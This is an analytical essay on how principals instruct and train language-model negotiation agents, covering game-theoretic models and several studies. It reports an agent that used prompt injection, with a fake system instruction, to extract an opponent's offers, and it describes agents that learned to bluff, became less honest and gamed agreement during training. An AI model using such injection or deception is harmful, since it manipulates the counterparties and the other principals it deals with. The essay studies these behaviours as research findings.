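A principal who sends a language-model agent into a negotiation has to decide how the agent should bargain. Mohan could tell his agent to fight for every pound or to be friendly and flexible. Which works better depends partly on what Aruna has told hers. Economists call it strategic delegation when a principal chooses an agent, or the agent's incentives, for the effect on the other side.

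In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. This works like a politician's public promise, provided the other side knows about it. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied similar reasoning to competing firms in 1987. An owner who rewards her manager for sales as well as profit gets a manager who produces more, and a rival who knows this produces less. But if both owners do this, the firms together produce too much and drive down the price. With two identical firms, constant costs and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, each firm earns 28 percent less than if both managers had maximised profit alone.

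### A game between two principals

Suppose two principals have a surplus of 10 to divide, and each tells its agent to be either soft or hard. Two soft agents get 5 each. When a hard agent meets a soft one, the hard agent gets 7 and the soft agent gets 3. Two hard agents reach an impasse and get nothing with probability *p*, and otherwise get 5 each, so each averages 5(1 − *p*). The table shows each principal's own utility, with the row principal's first.

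| | Other agent soft | Other agent hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own agent soft | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Own agent hard | 7, 3 | 5(1 − *p*), 5(1 − *p*) |

Against a soft agent, "hard" is always the better instruction, because a hard agent gets 7 and a soft one gets 5. Against a hard agent, a soft one gets 3 and a hard one averages 5(1 − *p*), which is more than 3 if *p* is below 0.4. So below 0.4, each principal does better with "hard" whatever the other chooses. If *p* is 0.2, both choose "hard" and average 4, although they would each have got 5 with soft agents. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, because each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

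If *p* is above 0.4, each principal wants a hard agent only when the other's is soft. The game then has two equilibria in which one agent is hard and the other soft. Both have a total of 10, but each principal prefers the one that gives it 7. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each principal chooses "hard" with a probability *h* that leaves the other indifferent between the two instructions. A soft agent averages 5(1 − *h*) + 3*h*, or 5 − 2*h*. A hard one averages 7(1 − *h*) + 5(1 − *p*)*h*, or 7 − 2*h* − 5*ph*. These are equal when *h* = 0.4/*p*.

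At *p* = 0.8, each principal therefore chooses "hard" half the time. Two hard agents meet in a quarter of negotiations and fail in four-fifths of those, so a fifth of all negotiations end in impasse and the average total is 8 out of 10. Here are the results for other values of *p*, using the mixed equilibrium where *p* is above 0.4:

| *p* | Chance of choosing "hard" | Negotiations that fail | Average total |
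| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 100% | 20% | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 30% | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 27% | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% | 8.0 |
| 1.0 | 40% | 16% | 8.4 |

The total is lowest, at 6, when *p* is about 0.4. Above that, a clash between hard agents is so damaging that principals choose them less often, and the total rises again.

The hard agent's average minus the soft agent's is 2 − 5*ph*, where *ph* is the share of a hard agent's negotiations that fail. With these payoffs, a hard agent does better on average than a soft one as long as fewer than 40 percent of its negotiations fail. If a hard agent could take only 6 from a soft one, the limit would be 20 percent.

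Schelling's point about visible instructions matters most when *p* is high. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and Mohan can prove, before Aruna writes her prompt, that his agent is hard and that he can't change it. Her best reply is a soft agent, which gets her 3, while a hard one would average 1. The agents then reach a deal every time and the total is 10, so Mohan's commitment doesn't reduce their joint utility. But if both commit to hard agents at the same time, four out of five negotiations fail.

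Real principals can choose from far more than two instructions, and they don't know the payoffs in advance. Researchers can estimate the payoffs by making agents play each other. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) treats prompts as strategies. It computes an equilibrium over a small set of prompts, adds new prompts and recomputes the equilibrium. In a game where two agents schedule a meeting, the final equilibrium used roughly the same mix of prompts as the Nash bargaining solution. So principals who choose instructions selfishly may do little damage to their joint utility in some games. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues estimate a similar game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, where agents divide a set of items. The strategies in that game are whole language models, so a principal chooses which model to send.

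### Warm and dominant agents in the MIT competition

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 participants from over 40 countries wrote their own prompts for negotiation agents. Over two rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: a chair sale, where price was the only issue, and a rental contract and a job contract, each with several issues. Participants could practise on other scenarios, including a different rental contract, but didn't see the final ones before submitting their prompts.

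Besides value claimed and value created, the competition measured subjective value and efficiency. Subjective value is how the opponent, also a language model, rated the impression the agent left. Efficiency is the number of turns the negotiation took.

Vaccaro and colleagues then had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant telling the agent to be friendly and show understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant telling it to be firm and push its own interests. The scores are separate, so a prompt can be high on both. The table shows how each trait was related to the results, first for all negotiations and then for only those that ended in a deal.

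| | All negotiations | Deals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth and own points (several issues) | higher | lower |
| Warmth and joint total (several issues) | higher | no significant difference |
| Dominance and own points (several issues) | no significant difference | higher |
| Dominance and value claimed (price only) | higher | higher |

Warm agents got fewer points per deal but made more deals, and they earned more points overall. They also raised the joint total, apparently only by avoiding impasses, since their deals were worth no more to the two sides combined than other agents' deals. This creates value differently from the trades across issues described earlier. Warm agents asked more questions, which might have helped them find such trades, but there is no clear sign of this in their deals.

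Comparing only completed deals may exaggerate how much warm agents concede. Some of their deals are with stubborn opponents that would have walked away from a colder agent, and those deals probably have poor terms. A warm agent could therefore average less per deal than a cold one even if it did just as well against every opponent they could both reach a deal with.

Dominant agents did better in the chair sale, even counting impasses. In the multi-issue contracts, they got more from each deal but had no significant advantage once impasses were counted. In terms of the hard/soft game, their failure rate was below the break-even point in the chair sale and close to it in the contracts.

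According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, many participants expected a ruthless agent to do best. One wrote a prompt called "The Art of the Deal", which told the agent that only winning mattered and that it should use ruthless tactics. MIT Sloan (2026) reports in a press release about the study that other agents routinely walked away from this agent. It reached so few deals that it struggled even to claim value. The study was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

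"Therapist 2.0" did much better. Its instructions were to build rapport above all else, as a therapist and not a negotiator, but also to use whatever it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. The hard/soft game can't represent such an agent because it treats toughness as a single choice. An agent can make large demands politely, which may let it keep most of the 7 while provoking fewer impasses. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so an agent with both seems to get the effects of each but no extra benefit from combining them. If two agents both use this method and insist on 7 out of 10, they still have a conflict, because they can't both get it.

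The overall winner, NegoMate, succeeded more through preparation than tone. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it wrote out its role and objectives, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the opposing model in an ordinary message. The message included what looked like a system instruction, which told the opponent to list three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see them. An agent with access to the other side's true limit can demand almost everything with little risk of an impasse, as Mohan could when Aruna proved her cost.

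MIT Sloan presents the main result as evidence that kindness works, and says that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones. But participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who thought to ask for empathy may have written better prompts in other ways. Adding a warm or cold paragraph at random to otherwise identical prompts would test whether the warmth itself made the difference.

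### Model strength and instructions in Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents trade their real belongings, whereas the MIT competition used invented goods. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic put the answers in the agent's prompt. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel. Each had $100 to spend and got no further help from the employee it represented.

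Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees exchanged only the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Some employees asked for a friendly agent, since they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted an aggressive one, and one buyer told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily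 be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

Aggressive instructions may still have had an effect. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about $4 either way for the buyers, so they might have saved a few dollars per item by being aggressive or lost as much. For sellers, adjusting for the asking price leaves only the effect of tone, even though naming a high price is itself a way of telling an agent to be tough. But people with high asking prices may simply have had better things to sell, which would justify the adjustment. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

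The choice of model had a clearer effect. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In two of the markets, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. The extra $27 came from the buyer, so it added nothing to the buyer and seller's joint gain.

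This creates a dilemma much like the one with hard agents. Each side gains about $2.50 per item by switching to the stronger model. But if both switch, the two price effects nearly cancel, and the estimated price rises by only 23 cents. If the stronger model costs more to run, both principals may be worse off than if they had kept the weaker one, unless it also helps them make deals they would otherwise have missed.

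In the two mixed markets, people with Opus agents made 2.07 more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. This is some evidence that Opus agents create more value, because an extra deal, unlike a higher price, can create value.

But some of those extra deals may have been deals that other people lost. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, one person gains a deal and another loses one. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, an average of about 196, whereas the all-Opus market that counted produced 186. One market is too few to be sure, but there is no sign here that replacing Haiku agents with Opus ones increases the number of deals overall. Even if that number stays the same, the joint total rises if the Opus agent's principal values the lamp more than the Haiku agent's does.

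A completed deal also doesn't guarantee a joint gain, because the agents relied on only a short interview. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set of deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. So a principal may never notice losing a few dollars per sale because of a weaker agent.

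### One greedy party among six

A tough agent can do more harm when many parties have to agree. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents negotiated over a construction project, such as a new airport. One agent represented the company that wanted to build it, another represented the body that would help fund it, and the other four represented groups with reasons to support, restrict or oppose it. They had to settle five issues, whose options could be combined in 720 ways. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. A deal needed the support of at least five parties, including the company and the funder, and about 55 of the combinations could get that support.

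The agents talked for 24 rounds, and then the company's agent made a final proposal. Abdelnabi and colleagues described each agent's objective as a weighted sum of its own score and its estimates of the others' scores, much like the objective with the weight λ. A compromising agent weights its own score no more than anyone else's, while a greedy agent weights its own far more. A saboteur prefers no deal at all, and may put a negative weight on one victim's score. The prompts expressed these objectives only in words, for instance by instructing compromising agents to accommodate others, and didn't specify which deals to propose.

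With GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, a single change of instructions could have a large effect:

| Instructions | Negotiations that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| all six compromising | 81% |
| two supporters of the project greedy | 65% |
| one party that wants restrictions greedy | 57% |
| the company greedy | 27% |
| one saboteur, free to choose a victim | 63% |
| one saboteur, with a set victim | 58% |

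Each rate comes from about 20 negotiations, so some of the smaller drops might be chance, but the drop from 81 to 27 percent is too large for that. When talks fail, the company gets a fallback equal to its minimum score. To match a compromising company's average score, a greedy one would therefore have to gain three times as much over that minimum in each successful negotiation. The other five parties also lose most of their chances of a deal, whatever they have told their own agents.

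A greedy agent in one of the other roles sometimes pulled the final deal toward its own demands at the expense of the company or the remaining parties. A minor party therefore has more reason to be greedy than the company does. The company's agent has to make a final proposal that the others will accept, so it can adjust the deal to suit one stubborn party, but no other agent can do this if the company refuses to compromise.

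The model's ability also mattered. GPT-4 agents proposed deals that fitted their instructions, but GPT-3.5, an older model, failed to do so with the same instructions. Replacing only the company's GPT-4 agent with GPT-3.5 reduced the success rate from 81 to 50 percent. The stronger model raised the joint total by making agreement more likely, whereas the price effects in Project Deal only moved money between buyers and sellers.

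### Why toughness matters more in some negotiations

The instructions in these studies differ greatly in strength. Participants in the MIT competition wrote whole strategies and had several days to test them against other agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues put each agent's incentive in its initial prompt and repeated it in every round. In Project Deal, a request to be aggressive was one remark in an interview of less than ten minutes that also covered asking prices and everything else the person wanted. The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout. But "negotiate hard" doesn't tell an agent how much to ask for or when to walk away, so it may change the tone of the messages more than the offers.

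When a negotiation covers several issues, a tough agent may miss good trades as well as lose deals, which fits the finding that dominance helped more reliably in the chair sale than in the contracts. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) reports something similar from 1,500 simulated negotiations. When there were more issues and the parties valued them differently, agents agreed more often, but aggressive negotiation brought in less surplus. Agents can also miss such trades without being told to be tough, as they did in AgenticPay.

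The most important difference may be how easily the parties can go elsewhere. Suppose each principal in the hard/soft game can now get 4 from somebody else if the talks fail. A soft agent would refuse anything below 4, so a hard agent can take at most 6 from it. Two hard agents average 5(1 − *p*) + 4*p* each, or 5 − *p*.

| | Nothing elsewhere | 4 elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from being hard against a soft agent | 2 | 1 |
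| Joint loss from an impasse | 10 | 2 |
| "Hard" is better against a hard agent if | *p* is below 0.4 | *p* is below 1 |

When negotiators have good alternatives, "hard" is the better instruction in almost every case, but the choice matters much less. Project Deal was such a market, with more than 500 items for sale and dozens of possible partners. A buyer who disliked an aggressive seller could spend the money on something else, and the seller could wait for another buyer. The six parties in Abdelnabi and colleagues' game had only one project to agree on, so one greedy agent could prevent a deal for all of them.

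### Principals who overrule their agents

Strategic delegation assumes that a principal gives an agent its instructions and then lets it act. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested whether people are willing to do this. They recruited 243 people to play Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three, with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An "advisor" suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. A "coach" commented on the player's planned move. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

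In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI had reached 53.7 percent of the highest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's effect significant, but it wasn't significant after they corrected for three comparisons. The estimate also looks rather high, because groups with a delegate reached about 62 percent, while AI agents playing all three roles in simulations reached 59.5 percent. People in the delegate groups still proposed more than half of their completed trades by hand. Perhaps people and agents complement each other, but some of the increase is probably luck.

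Zhu and colleagues argue that people filter out the AI's best ideas. In the advisor games, completed trades that players proposed with the AI's help created about 20 percent more joint gain than those they proposed alone. But players often changed or ignored the advice and went back to cautious, even trades, such as one chip for one chip, similar to the even split between Ana and Ben. With the coach and the delegate, the AI's advantage was only about 6 percent and could be due to chance.

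Time pressure may explain part of this filtering. Players had 60 seconds to propose a trade, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. Players with the advisor then had to read its suggestion and decide what to do with it, whereas the delegate acted for them. People with more time might follow good advice more often.

For another game, 44 percent of the participants said they would choose the advisor and only 19 percent the delegate. Many who preferred the advisor liked keeping control, which would make Schelling's tactic hard to use. If Aruna knows that Mohan reviews every offer before his agent sends it, she has little reason to believe that the agent's demand is final, because Mohan can still change his mind.

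## What models learn when the reward is cooperative, self-interested or competitive

A prompt affects an agent only while the agent is using it, whereas training changes the model itself. Training on the same game can therefore produce different negotiators, depending on whose points the reward counts.

### Hard bargaining in the first Deal or No Deal agents

Lewis and colleagues trained a model to imitate human dialogues, but it compromised too readily. They improved it in two ways, with the self-interested reinforcement learning described earlier (λ = 0) and with planning. When planning, the agent drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the highest average score for itself.

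Against the imitating model, the two methods together raised the agent's average from 5.4 to 8.3 points. The partner's average fell from 5.5 to 4.2, but the total rose from 10.9 to 12.5. The results against people were quite different. In this table, failed games count as zero except in the last column, which covers only completed deals.

| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points | Total | Games with a deal | Total per deal |
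| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 76.5% | 13.8 |
| reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67.3% | 13.9 |
| planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72.1% | 14.5 |
| both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57.2% | 15.1 |

The agent with both methods made the best deals, and 82.4 percent of them were Pareto-optimal, compared with 66.2 percent for imitation alone. But it reached so few deals that people scored 1.6 points less on average against it than against the imitation-only agent, while the agent did no better. Lewis and colleagues blame its aggressive tactics. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitating model than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in.

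The agents also learned to feign interest in objects they didn't want, a tactic nobody had programmed. In one game, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It opened by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books as if this were a concession, kept both hats and scored 10 points to the person's 6. The bluff didn't reduce their combined score, because no other division of those objects is worth more than 16, but it may have kept the agent from having to give up a hat.

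That agent was planning as well as drawing on its training, so training alone may not explain the bluff. Lewis and colleagues also had no agents with a cooperative reward, which might have learned to bluff too.

### Selfish and prosocial agents without a language

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison with neural networks that started with no language. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had private values between 0 and 10 for the three items. "Selfish" agents earned their own points (λ = 0), and "prosocial" agents earned the sum of both agents' points (λ = 1).

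The agents took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. Cao and colleagues let the agents see each other's proposals in some versions but hid them in others, so that an agent had to decide whether to accept without knowing what it would get. The agents could sometimes also exchange strings of symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Economists call such messages cheap talk, because sending them carries no penalty, they commit nobody to anything and they can't be checked.

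The table shows the agents' joint points as a share of the maximum.

| | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The selfish agents never learned to use the symbols. They mostly repeated a single symbol regardless of what was in the pool, and proposed taking everything. Among the prosocial agents, the second mover learned to describe its values, and the first mover used that description to propose a division. A separate program could identify the second mover's values from the symbols 81 percent of the time for prosocial agents, compared with 25 percent for selfish agents and 20 percent by chance.

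Cao and colleagues conclude that cooperation seems to be necessary for language to emerge. But language accounts for only a small part of the difference in joint points between prosocial and self-interested agents. Prosocial agents earned 95 percent of the possible joint points without communicating and 99 percent when they could exchange symbols.

One possible reason is that most of the benefit of the prosocial reward may come from agents leaving behind items they don't much want. Suppose the two agents' values for an item are independent and equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. Giving each item to whoever values it more yields 6.8 points per item on average. Giving everything to one agent yields 5 points, or 73 percent of that maximum, which is close to what the selfish agents achieved without visible proposals. If one agent takes only the items worth more than 5 to it and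 leaves the rest to the other, the pair gets about 93 percent of the maximum, without the first agent learning anything about the other.

Selfish agents did negotiate once they could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. Both reduced their demands during the game, and each got more than half of the points the whole pool was worth to it. Self-interest therefore prevented only non-binding communication. This roughly matches the standard theory of cheap talk, in which messages carry less information the further the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, describes similar failures in another study of self-interested agents. Unlike language models, though, these agents started without a language and had to invent one during training.

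Cao and colleagues also trained a selfish agent in a community of ten others, some selfish and some prosocial, and then tested it on the prosocial ones. When half of the community was prosocial and the agents could exchange symbols, the selfish agent got essentially every point available to it. A prosocial agent has little defence against this because, at λ = 1, it values a deal that gives it nothing and its partner 10 points at 10, and no deal at zero.

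Exploitation was easier when agents could recognise their partners. With only one prosocial agent in the community and no symbols, a selfish agent that moved first got 81 percent of its maximum from the prosocial agent when partners were anonymous and 96 percent when they had name tags.

### Three rewards for one language model

Liao and colleagues made this comparison with a language model, training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal three times, with λ set to 0, 1 and −1. Each time, the model did up to ten rounds of self-play, learning only from dialogues with above-average rewards. They then tested the self-interested and cooperative models with people, collecting 1,175 dialogues. They paid people 20 cents for each of their own points in the self-interested game and 10 cents for each joint point in the cooperative one, so people's incentives changed along with the model's.

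| | λ = 0, before | λ = 0, after | λ = 1, before | λ = 1, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Reward with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Deals with a copy | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Deals with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Pareto-optimal games with a copy | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| Pareto-optimal games with people | 8.9% | 49.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

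The rewards after training are the best the model reached in any round, whereas the percentages describe it after the tenth.

The two rewards also changed how the model talked. Cooperative dialogues grew much longer, and the agents often told each other exactly what every object was worth to them. Self-interested dialogues became shorter and used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suggest that cooperative agents gain from sharing everything they know, while self-interested agents that argued for too long often lost track and failed to agree. Those games scored zero, so the training procedure discarded them.

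The agents' prompts differed along with their rewards, because each prompt described the agent's objective. The prompt alone had some effect. Before training, the model broke the game's formatting rules in 14 percent of self-interested games and 56 percent of cooperative ones. Some of the difference between the trained models may therefore come from their prompts.

### Agreeing more often or bargaining better

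The cooperative reward of 12.1 counts both players' points, while the self-interested reward of 5.8 counts only one player's. Two self-interested copies averaging 5.8 each produce a joint total of 11.6, half a point below the cooperative total, in a game where perfect play would average 15. GPT-4, which Liao and colleagues tested without training, shows the same pattern. It scored 4.3 in the self-interested game and 8.8 in the cooperative one, for joint totals of 8.6 and 8.8.

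Doubling a model's average score gives the joint total only when the model plays a copy of itself. With people, the self-interested model averaged 4.9, but its human partners may have scored more or less, so the joint total could be well above or below 9.8.

Most of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. In the self-interested game with a copy of itself, the model's score rose about 14.5-fold and its rate of agreement rose 14.2-fold, so the average deal was worth only slightly more than before. In the cooperative game, the score rose about 17-fold and the rate of agreement about 13-fold, so the average deal was worth roughly 30 percent more. These ratios are rough because the model made very few deals before training and the starting scores are rounded.

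Among completed deals, the joint total after training was about 12.0 points with the self-interested reward and 13.3 with the cooperative one. The cooperative reward led to better deals, but the copies reached agreement slightly less often, which cancelled more than half of the advantage.

The difference in Pareto-optimality was larger. About 48 percent of the self-interested copies' deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with about 98 percent of the cooperative copies' deals. But the cooperative copies fell well short of the combined 15 points that perfect play would give them. Their deals were worth about as much as the average Pareto-optimal outcome, which Liao and colleagues calculate gives each player 6.6 points, or 13.2 in total. So they had learned not to leave an object with a player who had no use for it, but they may have been no better than chance at choosing among the Pareto-optimal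 divisions.

A separate experiment supports the view that the model was mainly learning how to play. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on about 300 example games played by GPT-4, without self-play. It then scored 5.5 in the self-interested game and 11.3 in the cooperative one, nearly as high as after ten rounds of self-play. Adding self-play after this training helped a little for a round or two, then made no further improvement.

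### Fewer false messages, but perhaps not less bluffing

Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the agents' messages for three faults: misstating what an object was worth to the speaker, proposing an impossible division, and contradicting what the players had agreed. The share of faulty messages fell from 27 to 6 percent with the self-interested reward and from 24 to 4 percent with the cooperative one. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deceptive agents that Lewis and colleagues had trained, and infer that being mostly honest can be a reasonable strategy even when interests partly conflict.

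The two findings are compatible. GPT-3.5 began by inventing objects and forgetting its own values, and removing those errors makes its messages more accurate whether or not it has become more honest. The decline shows that outright false statements became rare, but the check would miss the bluff described earlier. An agent that asks for four books it doesn't want can mislead its partner without stating a false value, proposing an impossible division or breaking an agreement.

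### Why a competitive reward taught so little

At λ = −1, any deal that gives Ana a positive reward gives Ben an equally negative one, so he would do better to refuse and get zero. Both could accept a deal that gave them equal points, but neither would gain from it. No division of their pool gives them equal points, so every deal leaves one of them worse off than no deal.

When the reward is competitive, the players have no reason to talk. Anything Ben learns that raises his reward lowers Ana's by the same amount, so she gains nothing by telling him the truth, and he has no reason to believe her.

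The competitive reward also left few dialogues to train on. The two players' rewards always cancel out, so the average is zero, and the usual rule of keeping above-average scores would have kept only the winner's side of an unequal deal. Unequal deals were so rare that Liao and colleagues also kept dialogues where the players agreed and both scored zero.

The model then learned to reach agreement with itself more often by listing, in its final proposal, the objects the other player should take instead of its own. Suppose two such agents, in Ana's and Ben's positions, have agreed that she gets the hats and he gets the book and the balls. Ana's agent submits the book and three balls, and Ben's submits the two hats. The submissions add up to the pool, so the deal counts, but each agent receives what it meant the other to have. Ana gets 4 points and Ben gets none. Because her reward is 4, her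 side of the dialogue goes into the next round of training.

An ordinary partner in Ben's position would also submit the book and three balls, so the two submissions would conflict and both players would get nothing. This is roughly what happened in testing. Liao and colleagues played each round's model against GPT-4 in 100 games and found no significant improvement. In preliminary tests with people, about 95 percent of games ended without a deal.

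Self-play failed here even though its theoretical guarantee applies to strictly competitive games. The guarantee concerns optimal play, and a player that always refuses to agree is already playing optimally in this game, because it can never get less than zero. A better procedure might have taught the model to take advantage of GPT-4's mistakes, but it couldn't have made a deal attractive to both sides.

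### Copies and strangers

Submitting the wrong player's share is an extreme example of a habit that works only if both players have it. The cooperative model had a milder version of this problem. About 98 percent of its deals with a copy of itself were Pareto-optimal, but only about 59 percent of its deals with people were. Its long messages may have contributed. Liao and colleagues noticed that people sometimes didn't read them to the end and then submitted proposals that didn't match. The model had no reason to learn to write shorter messages in self-play, because a copy always reads the whole message.

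More training with a copy of itself can make an agent worse at negotiating with people. The cooperative model's average score with people peaked at 11.6 points and was falling before the tenth round. The decline was probably substantial, because after the tenth round the model agreed with people in 64.0 percent of games. To still average 11.6 points, it would have needed about 18 points per deal, which is more than perfect play averages.

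The self-interested model had less of this problem. About 64 percent of its deals with people were Pareto-optimal, compared with 48 percent of its deals with a copy of itself. People may have found improvements that two copies missed. But there is no sign that training made the model better at bargaining with people. Its scores with them tended to rise over the rounds of training (a correlation of 0.29), but the correlation disappears among games that ended in a deal (−0.04). Among deals with a copy, part of the correlation remained (0.34), so whatever the model had learned about getting better terms worked only against a copy.

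Still, training with copies raised scores with people far more than earlier research would have predicted. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to develop a private way of communicating. Playing a copy may also be a little like playing a varied group, because a language model has learned from the writing of many people.

### Recent training for one side's gain

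GPT-3.5 had so much to learn about the rules that its training revealed little about bargaining. Newer models can usually reach a deal before training, and recent work has concentrated on getting them better deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) treats following the rules and getting good terms as separate parts of the reward, since a model can send correctly formatted offers and still accept a deal that makes no sense.

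Self-interested rewards are still common. In *IB-RL* (2026), agents play Deal or No Deal with a prompt that tells them they earn nothing for the other player's score or for total welfare. The prompt also tells them that a moderate deal is better than none and that they should use no deal only after repeated attempts have failed. This advice may prevent the failures that Lewis and colleagues' stubborn agents had with people, but it also means the agents' willingness to compromise comes partly from their instructions.

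*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters extracted more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The model also kept its advantage against stronger opponents it had not faced in training, and against hostile ones. This is better evidence of skill against unfamiliar opponents than a score against a copy of itself would be. But some or all of the extra surplus may have come from the other side's share.

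*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) measured both sides' gains and found that self-play can reduce their total. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to buy and sell. When buyer and seller trained together, they closed fewer deals than the untrained model did, and the price moved in the seller's favour. In one condition, the seller's average gain rose by 0.15 on a normalised scale and the buyer's fell by 0.22, so their combined gain fell by 0.07. The largest such fall in any condition was 0.14.

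Honesty also declined. In a condition where the study could measure both sides, the trained seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 or 0.43, depending on the training algorithm, while buyers became more credulous. Training only the seller reduced honesty by as much as 0.72. This is the opposite of what Liao and colleagues found, perhaps because a newer model makes fewer careless errors, so deliberate misstatements affect the score more. The two studies also use different games and definitions of honesty.

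### A score for buyers

Some researchers have tried to replace profit with a richer measure of what a negotiator wants. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, built a test called AgoraBench, in which a buyer and a seller bargain in nine kinds of market, including monopolies and markets where the parties may deceive each other. The buyer's MERIT score is a weighted sum of three numbers:

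- **Consumer surplus.** This is the buyer's gain as a share of the total surplus, or (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost).
- **Negotiation power.** This is how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's first offer, or (first offer − price) / (first offer − seller's cost).
- **Acquisition ratio.** This is how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted, based on a program's comparison of their descriptions.

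Oh and colleagues fitted the weights, about 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10, to the choices of 180 people, who read pairs of negotiations and picked the better one. The resulting score predicted people's choices better than profit did (0.80 compared with 0.68, where 0.5 is chance).

MERIT doesn't count the seller's gain at all. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the buyer will pay up to $500, and the seller first asks for $550. If the buyer gets exactly the camera it wanted, two possible prices compare as follows:

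| Price | MERIT | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $450 | 2.20 | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| $410 | 2.84 | $90 | $10 | $100 |

The score rises by 0.64 although the total hasn't changed. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their study centres on the buyer and leaves out what sellers want.

A one-sided score can still increase the joint total if it rewards agreement, as MERIT does. A buyer who pays $490 gains only $10 but still scores about 1.56, mostly for getting the right camera. Oh and colleagues used the score as feedback in prompts, and separately trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to imitate the negotiations that people preferred. They did not use MERIT as a reward for reinforcement learning. When several products were for sale, the trained model's average score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its rate of agreement from 65.3 to 93.1 percent. Most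 of the higher score therefore came from extra deals, as it had with GPT-3.5, and each extra deal at a price between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit adds to the joint total. With only one product, the same training barely changed either number.

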